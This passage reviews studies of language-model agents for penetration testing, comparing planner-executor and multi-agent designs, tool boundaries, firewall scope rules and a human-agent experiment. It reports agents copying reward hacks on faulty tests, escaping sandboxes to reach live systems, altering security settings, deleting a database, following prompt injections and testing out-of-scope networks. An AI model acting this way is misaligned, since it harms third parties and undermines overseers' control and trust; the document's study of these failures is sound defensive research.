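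Deng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.2, adding one part at a time. On 104 short web challenges, better tools raised the success rate from 54 to 68 percent, adding the difficulty-guided search raised it to 77 percent, and adding a memory store raised it to 85 percent. On a practice network of five machines, the agent took over two with or without the better tools, three once the search was added, and four once the memory store was added. This supports the view that planning matters most when an attack has many stages. The new system also changed direction sooner than the original PentestGPT, after about 5 steps on a branch instead of 12.

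The agent failed on one of 13 practice machines. That machine used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service but dropped the branch after three failed attempts, although it was the only way in. The score does not separate hopeless tasks from tasks that need a new idea.

### The same model in three designs

Bouchari and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on what the split itself contributes, because they used the same model, GPT-5, in all three designs they compared. They ran each design three times on each of 30 web challenges. The first design was an executor alone. The second added an evaluator, a second model role that scores the executor's reason for each tool call and can send it back for revision up to three times. The third also added a planner, which explores the target and writes a plan for the other two.

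| | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Solved all three times | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Average steps | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average duration | 337 s | 799 s | 926 s |

The extra roles did not extend what the agent could solve at its best, but they made it more reliable and cheaper. The executor alone was more likely to get sidetracked. In one run it found a way past a filter, then spent its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag. The agent took longer with the extra roles because the planner and evaluator run on every challenge, even an easy one. For a client who pays for one test, reliability may matter more than the best result from three attempts.

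The choice of model made a bigger difference to how many challenges the agent solved. A lone executor with the older GPT-4.1 solved only 9, while Claude Code with Opus 4.5, which had no security-specific design, also solved 19. All these models date from 2025, so the ceiling of 19 is weak evidence of what current models can solve. The benefit of the split may have changed too. Deng and colleagues' 2026 study found that five older systems scored between 27 and 39 percent on web challenges with GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 percent with GPT-5, so the choice of design made less difference with the better model.

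### A wrong plan, carried out well

Bouchari and colleagues also checked the plans themselves. The planner named the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the other two roles turned 19 of those plans into a solution. None of the designs solved the seven challenges where the planner didn't name the right weakness, so no executor made up for a wrong plan. Those seven may also have been the hardest challenges.

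In the test of the four networks, separating planning from execution helps when call 90 depends on a machine name from call 10 that was later left out of a summary. A planner that keeps a record outside the conversation can still look up the name and connect it with a newly found login. The executor gets a short, clear task and is less likely to drift from it.

The same arrangement can lead the agent into the payroll network. Suppose the planner reads the file with the login details and wrongly records the server as another machine in B. The task becomes "use the recovered login to connect to the backup server in B". A fresh executor session sees the task and the quoted file but not the history that might raise a doubt, and it connects at the first attempt. The address and login are exact quotations, so they satisfy the evidence rule. An evaluator that judges each step against the plan also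 finds no error.

A controller can stop the task if it checks the target's actual address, rather than the planner's label, against the exclude list. This check covers only the target named in the task. If the executor opens a second connection while running the task, a controller that checks only tasks and results will detect it only afterward, from the log.

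## When several agents work better than one

A single model that writes a plan and then carries it out in the same conversation is one agent with two roles. In a multi-agent system, several model instances share the task and each has its own context. Peng and colleagues also require each agent to have some authority to make decisions. PentestGPT v2's developers call it a single agent although a summariser works beside the executor, while in other frameworks the same kind of summariser counts as an agent. Two of the frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested were configured with a second agent that never ran, so the researchers counted both frameworks as single agents.

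Giving a worker agent its own context keeps other agents' output from interfering with its task, but the worker then has only the information the harness passes to it. Multi-agent designs therefore differ mainly in what information passes between the agents.

### Five structures

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, built five structures for finding a weakness in a program:

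- **Single agent.** One agent lists the weaknesses it suspects, most likely first, and tests them in turn until a test succeeds.
- **Independent workers.** Three agents each do the whole job. Nothing passes between them, and at the end the harness keeps the best result.
- **Peer voting.** Three agents examine the target separately, and each casts one vote for the weakness it thinks most likely. The harness tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
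- **Central coordinator.** A planning agent lists suspected weaknesses and passes one to a specialist, which tests it. If the test succeeds, a validator checks the result again.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator and a second agent each propose weaknesses. The harness tests one from each and keeps the better result, which a validator may check again.

David and Gervais gave all five the same prompts, tools and limits per run. They used 20 programs of 15 to 44 lines, each with one planted weakness. Ten were web services and ten were compiled programs that answer over a network. The agents attempted each program with and without its source code. With three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), this made 600 runs. A run counted as a validated detection only if the agent named the right class of weakness and ordinary code confirmed that the exploit worked.

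| Structure | Validated detection | Cost per validated finding | Median time to first validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53 s |
| Independent workers | 64.2% | $0.143 | 112 s |
| Peer voting | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98 s |
| Central coordinator | 36.7% | $0.115 | 111 s |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169 s |

The independent workers found the most, and the single agent was the cheapest and fastest. Each worker was essentially a copy of the single agent, so using independent workers amounted to running the single agent three times and keeping the best result. This cost about $0.09 per run, compared with $0.03 for the single agent. In 120 runs, the independent workers produced 16 more validated findings than the single agent, at an extra cost of about $0.47 per additional finding.

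The independent workers' extra attempts helped more when the agents could not see the source code. Without source code, the independent workers succeeded in 53.3 percent of runs and the single agent in 33.3 percent. With source code, the figures were 75.0 and 68.3 percent, and the confidence interval for the difference extended to zero. Testers who know little about the company's software are closer to working without source code. The kind of target mattered even more than the structure. Across all structures, agents succeeded in 74.3 percent of runs on web services and 25.3 percent on compiled programs.

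The coordinator's planner ranked its guesses, but the harness tested only the top one, so the run failed if that guess was wrong. The validator could reject a success but couldn't send the agents after another guess. Peer voting and the hybrid tested at most two guesses, the single agent could work down a whole list, and the independent workers had three whole lists. The scores roughly follow that order, so the experiment compares how many guesses each design could test as much as how its agents communicated. The coordinator's low score is therefore weak evidence about coordinators that choose a new task after every result, as PentestGPT's current supervisor does.

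### Why three tries did not give 88 percent

If the three workers' failures were statistically independent, the team would fail only when all three happened to fail. With a success rate of 50.8 percent each, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.508)³ = 1 − 0.119 = 0.881, or 88 percent.

The actual rate was 64.2 percent. Most of the shortfall comes from averaging easy cases with ones that were never solved. Each target was tested with and without source code, which gives 40 cases. In 11 of them, every structure failed with every model, across 15 runs per case, so no structure could exceed 29/40, or 72.5 percent. On the other 29 cases, the single agent succeeded about 70 percent of the time. Three independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time, or about 71 percent over all 40 cases.

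Those 29 cases also vary in difficulty, and extra workers add little on cases where every worker nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Repeating the calculation with each case's own success rate over its 15 runs gives about 63 percent, close to the actual figure. This agreement is partly expected, because the 15 runs include those of the independent workers.

A hard target may be one that would defeat anybody, or one that exposes a blind spot the workers share. The three workers in a run used the same model and prompt, so they were likely to miss the same things. On two of the compiled programs, all 15 runs with source code named the right class of weakness, but none could demonstrate it. A fourth identical worker would probably have done the same. A worker with a different model, different tools or different information would have a better chance of adding something.

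*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that dividing a job among agents gives none of this redundancy, because each agent works on a different part and every part must succeed. Suppose that reaching network C requires a success in each of networks A, B and C, each with a one-in-two chance. Three specialists with one stage each would reach the end one time in eight. Three agents who all attempted the same stage would get through it seven times in eight, if their failures were independent. Specialists can still be worthwhile if specialising makes each much better at its own stage.

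### Thirteen frameworks and two plain coding agents

Tests of complete systems gave similar results. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source testing frameworks with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 22 web challenges, twice each. For comparison, they also tested two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, giving each a short prompt and a few general tools. Each success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130.

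The plain coding agents scored 72 and 69. Only four of the 13 frameworks beat them, with scores of 88, 83, 77 and 77. The lowest score was 18, from an autonomous version of the original PentestGPT. Three of the top six frameworks worked as single agents in practice. On a short web challenge, one agent that sees everything can try something, read the response and adjust without having to explain its actions to another agent.

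The winner, CTFSOLVER, uses several agents, but its design resembles that of the independent workers. One agent explores the website and suggests leads. Several others then pursue different leads in parallel, and the harness can stop the rest once one succeeds. Starting from different leads should make them less likely than identical workers to fail in the same way.

The agents in LuaN1ao, the runner-up, share much more with each other. They read and update a graph of tasks and a graph of established facts and their causes. Peng and colleagues say these graphs preserved details that other teams lost when their agents passed messages in ordinary prose.

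Several weaker teams had trouble with this kind of exchange. In the CHYing framework, a planner suggests two approaches with a confidence score for each, but the agent in charge often takes only the top one, much like David and Gervais's coordinator. In H-Pentest, three planners give one executor advice that sometimes conflicts. In another framework, the executor reports so little after a failure that the planner may order almost the same task again. These low scores could also have causes other than the number of agents. H-Pentest condenses its history after only 6,400 tokens, and CHYing keeps only the ten latest messages.

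Giving agents more tools or attack notes had mixed results. One framework scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference equal to one success on a medium challenge. On one task, the version with 115 tools never called the tool made for that class of weakness. Peng and colleagues also tested six frameworks without their knowledge bases, which are searchable collections of attack notes. Four scored higher without them and two scored lower.

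Cruiser changed the most, rising from 42 to 57. Its notes included sample passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it often failed to get past the login page. CTFSOLVER made better use of its collection by automatically running prepared checks on every page it found, which helped with a publicly known flaw. With only two attempts per challenge, changes of a few points could be due to chance. The Cruiser case still matters for teams because agents that consult the same bad notes can all make the same mistake.

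The choice of model had a larger effect. XBow-Comp, one of the frameworks that scored 77, rose to 99 with Claude Opus 4.6, which also used a helper agent that DeepSeek had never called. On one hard challenge, Opus handed the problem to the helper, which found the solution with none of the earlier failed attempts in its context. A fixed team would have run the helper on every challenge, including the easy ones. Bouchari and colleagues' same-model comparison also found that extra roles made results more consistent without increasing the number of challenges solved.

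### A study in which the team won easily

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, report a much larger advantage for a team. Their system, CAESAR, has separate roles for collecting evidence, forming hypotheses, planning, executing and validating. They tested it on 25 capture-the-flag tasks with four models, five times each. With GPT-5, the team succeeded in about 45 percent of runs and a single agent in about 10 percent.

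CAESAR and the single agent also differed in who ran their commands. CAESAR ran its own, while a person typed the single agent's commands and returned the output. Both had a limit of one hour per task. With GPT-5, the team averaged 24 to 30 minutes per task and the single agent 46 to 65, so the slow exchange with the operator may have prevented some successes. Bouchari and colleagues ran GPT-5 as a lone executor with its own tools, although Qi and colleagues explain their use of an operator by saying that most current models cannot issue terminal commands by themselves.

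Memory may explain even more of the difference. CAESAR kept validated lessons from each run as it repeated the same tasks. Its success rate on web tasks rose from about 40 percent in the first run to about 80 percent in the second. On reverse-engineering tasks, which require working out how a program works without its source code, it rose from near zero to about 80 percent by the fifth run. The single agent stayed near zero on the reverse-engineering tasks, so the team's first run was about the same. A company that pays for one test of its four networks gets the equivalent of that first run.

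CAESAR's validator also returned information about failures to the planning roles, which helped the agents abandon bad ideas. Qi and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of having several agents, because it did not give a lone agent the same terminal, memory and validator. It is good evidence that automated execution, checked memory and feedback help when combined, but weaker evidence that they require five agents.

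*Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner, executor and memory agent share a graph of the network. The system succeeded in all five runs of a small robotics exercise. But the paper compares it with another multi-agent system, so the result also leaves open whether one agent would have done as well.

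### How a mistake spreads

A shared memory lets agents build on each other's results, but it also passes on their mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim like an infection and gives a condition for its early growth:

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *β* is how readily an agent adopts an error from another agent, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop errors. The matrix *A* records which agents are exposed to which others. Its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), is the size of its largest eigenvalue and measures how strongly the pattern of connections amplifies an error.

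In a hypothetical team of six agents that all read each other's work, *ρ*(*A*) is 5. If five agents exchange messages only with a sixth at the centre, it is √5, or about 2.2. With *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.3, the error grows in the fully connected team, where *βρ*(*A*) is 0.5 and exceeds *δ*, but dies out in the team with a centre, where *βρ*(*A*) is about 0.22. With no connections, neither errors nor useful discoveries spread beyond the agent that made them. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, moderately sparse communication worked best, which fits this trade-off.

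Independence alone doesn't remove errors. On general tasks outside security, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that structures with a verification step contained errors better than independent workers did. David and Gervais's independent workers avoided this weakness because each tested its own claims with a fixed program before the harness compared the results, so a false claim stated confidently could not outrank a confirmed one.

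### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, most of them with gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

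In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The label acted partly as permission, since cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The remaining cheating suggests that the code also served as a worked example, because no honest solution passed the test.

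The experiment with an AI reviewer is the most relevant one for agents that check each other. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record as an example of how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated too.

Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' code, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

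Handing over to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. This favours harnesses that open a new executor session for each task.

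Susceptibility varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The percentages may not apply to security testing, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The nearest equivalent in security testing would be an agent that can't confirm a weakness and presents unrelated output as proof. The controller would then enter the result in a record that other agents read.

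Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. In a penetration test, a fixed program can serve the same purpose by checking whether the target changed. This avoids relying on the opinion of another model, which may miss the same errors as the worker if both agents are built on the same model.

Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, although Vaid leaves this for future research. Qi and colleagues do this in CAESAR, where only the validator can write to the lasting memory and the harness discards everything else after each round. However, they assume that every agent shares information honestly.

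Adding agents also raises the risk of overreach. Only one of three workers has to succeed to produce a finding, but a mistake by any of them is enough to breach the payroll network. If each worker had a 5 percent chance of connecting to D during a run, the chance that at least one of three independent workers would do so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. A shared record could raise the risk further, because if the controller logged the first connection to D as a completed task, the other two workers could take it as an example to follow.

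## Tools as the boundary between proposal and effect

A tool is the code that turns some of the model's text into an action. Any number of agents can propose a connection to the payroll server, but the connection happens only if the harness makes it. A rule that the harness applies to tool calls therefore works even if the model's output reflects lost context, a misinterpretation or an error copied from another agent. How much such a rule can achieve depends on the kind of tools the agent has.

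### The path of one tool call

At call 90, the model has found a login for a server in network D and proposes to connect. A well-equipped harness would handle the request in six stages:

1. **Parsing.** The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format: here a connection tool, an address and a login. The harness splits this into fields, or returns an error if the format is wrong.
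2. **Policy check.** Ordinary code compares the fields with a set of rules. It then lets the call through, refuses it or holds it for a person.
3. **Credentials.** The harness supplies the passwords or keys that the tool needs. It can keep them in a separate store, so that the model refers to a login by a label.
4. **Sandbox.** The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks within its reach.
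5. **Network.** The traffic leaves through a firewall, which passes or drops it according to its destination.
6. **Returned output.** The harness adds the output, shortened if necessary, to the prompt for call 91.

The harness could stop this call at the second, third or fifth stage. The third is the least obvious. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies that calls for a record of every login an agent finds, showing where the login came from, who owns it, when it expires and which target the agent may try it on. With such a record, the harness could refuse to release a login whose only target is in D.

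The sandbox helps less in penetration testing, because it mainly protects the tester's own computer. A coding agent can often work without a network connection, but a penetration test has to reach other machines.

Many harnesses lack some of these stages. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six widely used harnesses for coding agents. Three leave their sandbox off by default, and one has no sandbox. The other two turn it on by default but can rerun a failed command outside it if the user agrees.

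### Shells and narrower tools

The most flexible tool is a shell, a program that runs any command the model writes. A narrow typed tool, such as a scanner that takes one address and a range of ports, accepts only a few inputs of fixed types. A high-level action, such as "gain access to this machine", covers a whole stage of the work and leaves the details to other software.

| | What the harness can check | What the agent can still do |
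|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | The text of the command, but not reliably its effects | Almost anything that the sandbox and the network permit |
| Narrow typed tools | Each input, including the target's address | Any sequence of the operations that a developer has provided |
| High-level actions | The purpose and stated target of a whole stage | Choose stages and targets, but not methods |

Many harnesses try to make the shell safer with filters that match the text of commands against patterns. Zhong and colleagues explain that this is unreliable because many different commands can delete a file, and a filter has to cover all of them. The same command can also have different effects depending on its inputs and surroundings. For example, a command that looks routine may run a script that does something else entirely.

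Researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, or of flaws that would let them. In 77, a shell command could get around a restriction on one of the harness's built-in tools. In 52, a filter failed because it judged the command's text rather than its effect. The reports cover only failures, so they show which gaps exist but not how often agents go through them.

With a typed tool, the harness can compare the address field directly with the scope. But typed tools limit the agent to actions the developer foresaw, and penetration testing involves a lot of improvisation. Adding more tools doesn't easily fix this, since the framework performed hardly better with 115 tools than with 30. A tool that accepts free text for "extra options" can also become almost as unrestricted as a shell.

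### Incalmo's high-level actions

In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model plans an attack using five high-level actions, and ordinary code, called "task agents", carries them out. The paper tested these actions on 40 emulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines.

| Action | What the task agent does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanners to find vulnerable services |
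| Move to another machine | Finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it |
| Gain more privileges | Does the same for weaknesses within a machine |
| Find information | Searches common folders for important data and logins |
| Take data out | Finds the shortest path to the tester's machine and copies the data along it |

The model combines these actions in short Python functions, for example one that scans every external network in turn. Incalmo runs the function to get a list of tasks, which it passes to the task agents. The results go into a database that the model can query, so they don't fill up the prompt. Another service uses the database to work out possible routes to a target.

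Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one critical asset (a machine or data file) in 37 of the 40 networks. The best baseline, the same model with a shell and a prompt written with an expert's help, did so in 3. A network counted if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, but it obtained every critical asset on only 9, even with the attempts combined.

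Incalmo came with a library of working exploits, which could explain much of its lead. To test this, the researchers replaced the five actions with 19 smaller ones that mirrored the library. None of ten models then succeeded on any of ten networks, so the exploits alone were not enough. The system also depended on the ordinary code in its task agents. It could still succeed when Sonnet 3.5 replaced one of these agents, but it failed on all three networks tested when the model replaced all of them at once.

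These results apply to networks with known flaws and no defenders. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the advantage is probably smaller now. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the agent had to scan from inside as well as outside, and the planner seemed not to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results.

The same structure could help enforce a scope, because a harness could check the target of every task on the list before any of them runs. That check would not be enough on its own, because Incalmo's functions may use Python's standard library, which can open files and connections without going through the task agents. The task agents also choose details that the planner does not specify. For example, a request to copy data from C to the tester's machine involves two machines that are in scope, but the shortest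 path between them might run through one that is not.

### Three conditions from 1972

Computer scientists studied this kind of enforcement long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered how the US Air Force could keep secrets on a shared computer when any user might run a hostile program. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The system must always invoke the part that does the checking, nobody must be able to tamper with that part, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. All three conditions are harder to meet when a security agent has a shell.

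**Always invoked.** Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. A harness that checks shell commands has a similar gap, because the programs a command starts can open files and connections without another check. PentestGPT's controller leaves a wider gap because it checks only the task and the result.

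To close the gap, the check has to happen where the effect occurs. Zhong and colleagues did this for files with YoloFS, a file system that applies its rules to each file's location, whichever command tries to open it. YoloFS also holds back all changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the file system still held the changes from the other 3 for the user to reject. A connection to the payroll server can't be undone this way, so the network check has to happen before the connection is made.

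The tool boundary must be protected from tampering. If the harness keeps its rules in a file that the shell can write to, the agent can change them. Zhong and colleagues' reports include agents that altered the security settings of the editor they were running in. Security agents are especially hard to contain because their job is to find flaws in software, and the boundary is software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then reached live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

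Keeping the rules on a separate machine, where the agent has no account, makes tampering harder. But a failed attempt to break out doesn't prove that the boundary is sound. Anderson argued that when "tiger teams" tried to break into the computers of his day and found no flaw, the security of those systems remained unknown.

Anderson thought that the Honeywell operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too big to test completely. A short network rule may be small enough to verify. "Pass traffic to A, B and C and drop the rest" takes a few lines, and a tester can try it with a handful of connections. By contrast, two of the command filters that Zhong and colleagues examined have about 120 rules each, in roughly 5,000 lines of code, and still can't cover every command. But the firewall that applies the short rule usually runs on an operating system far larger than Honeywell's,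 and that software is too big to verify.

Anderson also described an easier case, in which users can submit queries but not write programs. He thought existing machines could support this securely, as long as every query went through the check and the system's builders were trustworthy. An agent with only typed tools is in roughly the same position as those users, whereas an agent with a shell can write programs.

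### Scope in the prompt and scope in the network

The testing firm could write "do not test network D" in the prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes reliance on such instructions as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". In 38 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the model ignored an instruction. In another 28, the instruction had dropped out of the prompt during a long session, so even a better model could not have followed it.

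A firewall that allows traffic only to A, B and C would drop the connection in either case, and also if the planner had mislabelled the server as part of B. This is safer than blocking only D, which would leave the rest of the internet open.

Four real incidents show what can happen when the prompt is wrong about network access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security evaluations in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Removing the connection would have prevented this whatever the models believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines a similar case where internet access was enabled deliberately,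 reports that the UK AI Security Institute no longer enables it as standard in its cyber tests.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, although once outside, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Restraint can evidently improve as models do, but a boundary that depends on it fails whenever a model doesn't hold back.

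A firewall around the agent's sandbox can't stop the agent from reaching D through B. Once the agent has a foothold in B, it can send commands to that machine, which can connect to D from inside the company. Only the traffic to B passes through the sandbox's firewall, and that traffic is in scope. The company therefore needs a second rule blocking connections from B to D during the test. This rule makes the test slightly less realistic, because it may block a route that a real intruder could use. The agent can still report that a file in B exposes a payroll login, and the company can check for itself whether its normal settings would have allowed the connection.

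The prompt remains useful alongside these rules. If a blocked connection times out, the agent may treat it as a technical obstacle and make dozens of calls looking for a way around it. The harness can instead return a message that the address is out of scope. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they ran, and giving the model a way to report weaknesses in the sandbox. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent.

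Enforced limits also need maintenance. Wang, Li and Tian found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or networks. But these boundaries tend to widen, because users click "always allow" and nothing later narrows the permission. The researchers trace a 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development.

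### Output from the target

The last stage of a tool call adds text from the tested system to the prompt. Other people control much of that text, including web pages, file contents and self-reported program names. In a penetration test, some of it may come from a machine that a real intruder has already taken over. The harness should treat all of it as untrusted input.

The text a tool returns may be false, as when a server reports the wrong version number. It may also contain instructions to the model. This technique, called prompt injection, played a part in 21 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. The model receives its task and the tool's output as text in the same prompt and cannot reliably tell them apart. One study in the review that Markovic describes found that a web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory that carried over to later sessions and other websites.

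Typed tools reduce the danger because a scanner can return a list of addresses and port numbers instead of free text, but the list may still include names that the target supplied. A second model that screens the output can help, but Wang, Li and Tian point out that an attacker may be able to manipulate it in the same way as the first. The firewall blocks the agent's connection to D whether a planted instruction or an honest mistake caused it, because the firewall doesn't process the tool's output.

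Planted text can still mislead the agent within the scope, for example by making a failed exploit look successful. The review found that agents often accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, and it recommends an independent check of each action's effects.

### What the rules leave undecided

Besides enforcing a list of addresses, code can restrict testing to certain hours, limit the rate of requests and refuse whole classes of tool. These rules all depend on properties that a program can read from the call or its context.

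The exploit at call 15 could satisfy all of these conditions, since its target is in A, the tool is permitted and the call comes at an allowed time. But the exploit might crash the customer portal, and a less disruptive test might provide enough evidence of the weakness. Wang, Li and Tian give a more ordinary example. Whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the owner uses them, and a list of forbidden commands doesn't include that information.

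A harness can flag call 15 as an exploit and hold it for a tester to review. To judge the call well, the tester has to know how fragile the portal is and how many customers are using it at that moment, but the request contains neither fact.

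## What happens when human testers work with an agent

A tester who has to judge the exploit at call 15 is supposed to supply what the harness lacks, such as a sense of how fragile the customer portal is. Most evaluations don't measure how well people do this, because they test agents alone. The fullest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who followed their survey of 167 people with an experiment. Forty testers attacked copies of the same network for eight hours, half of them with an agent and half without. The testers with an agent found much more, but were also far more likely to test systems that were out of scope.

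### Four ways of sharing the work

Of the 167 respondents, 103 worked in security, and 159 had used a model for penetration testing in the previous year, most often through a general coding agent such as Claude Code. Yu and colleagues asked these 159 how they usually divide the work and which problems they encounter most often.

| Way of working | Who does what | Users | Named overstepping of scope or safety limits as a frequent problem |
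|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistance | The person plans and tests, and asks the model for a command, an explanation or some code | 18 | 5.6% |
| Subtask delegation | The person hands over one task at a time and decides what comes next | 27 | 25.9% |
| Joint decision making | The person and the model work out the plan together | 54 | 16.7% |
| Goal-level delegation | The person sets the goal and the limits, and the model plans and carries out the steps under supervision | 60 | 43.3% |

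People who delegate whole goals to an agent complained most often that it went out of scope. Other respondents complained more often that the model misread the target or lost track of logins, sessions and network paths. Each respondent could name only two problems, so those who delegate whole goals may have named scope more often partly because technical problems were less pressing for them, not because their agents went out of scope more often. Respondents also chose their own way of working, and those who delegate whole goals may take on different jobs.

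Users who delegate the goal seldom leave the agent alone. Among all users, 86.8 percent said they still had to intervene, most of them only at key decision points. About three quarters substantially checked the model's output before building on it. When Yu and colleagues asked all 167 respondents to imagine a system that could do the whole technical job by itself, 85 percent still wanted a person involved. Of those, 65.5 percent cited the need to control risk and safety limits, and 53.5 percent cited the need to check results. One respondent considered the boundary controls fairly mature but had slowed down full automation because they found current models aggressive and hard to control on long tasks.

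These answers show what practitioners want people to do, but not whether people do it well.

### Forty testers, one network

The researchers paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other tester worked without any language model. Everyone received an entry address and a written scope, but no other information about the target. The target's layout resembled the four networks in the running example, with a public-facing zone and three internal networks that testers could reach only from a foothold.

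Experts checked every reported finding against the evidence and gave it between 1 and 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, with the same scope and time limit.

| | Testers with the agent | Testers without it | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Obtained a finding on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
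| Went out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the agent scored higher and reported more findings. High and critical findings account for nearly four fifths of the gap in mean scores, so the assisted testers were not just reporting more minor issues.

The agent seems to have helped testers mainly with getting inside. Among those who got inside, testers with the agent had findings on 7.77 systems on average, and testers without it had findings on 8.00. But the three who got in without the agent were probably among the strongest in their group, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

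A tester working without the agent had the best individual score, 158, while the best assisted score was 135. The unassisted group found 16 weaknesses that no assisted tester found, 11 of them of high or critical severity. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 entered through the same web application. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside entered through the network gateway, a route that didn't work for anyone using the agent. People who rely on the same model may share its blind spots, as identical worker agents do, so a company that hires a second tester for an independent opinion may benefit less if both testers use the same model.

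### Going out of scope

Yu and colleagues counted each operation against an unauthorised machine as one out-of-scope action, and also counted a scan of a whole forbidden subnet as one. Assisted testers took 505 such actions in total, but the median was 5.5 per tester. Four testers took between 85 and 133 each, or 87 percent of the total together. Without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers still went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 unassisted testers.

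An agent runs more commands in eight hours than a person does, so some increase in out-of-scope actions is expected, but these grew much faster than accepted findings. The assisted group made about five out-of-scope actions for every three accepted findings, compared with one for every 14 in the unassisted group. Testers who get further into a network also see more systems they aren't allowed to touch, which may explain part of the increase but not all of it, because at least two assisted testers went out of scope without any internal finding, and the agent alone did so 73 times.

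All the testers had given the agent explicit limits at the start. One asked it to test connections to two authorised subnets. The agent found another subnet outside the scope and tested that too, without being told to. In a different run, the agent refused to test networks outside the documented scope, but out-of-scope actions followed later in that run. A network rule of the kind described above would have blocked such connections if it also covered traffic from machines the agent had already taken over.

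### What the testers told the agent

All 20 assisted testers began by delegating the whole test to the agent. They then intervened 1,131 times, with a median of 44 each, or about once every 11 minutes. Yu and colleagues labelled each intervention by its purpose, sometimes with more than one label, and compared the agent's line of attack before and after it.

| Purpose of the intervention | Share of interventions | Agent switched to or added another line of attack |
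|---|---|---|
| Steering: naming the next target, method or priority | 48.1% | 44.7% |
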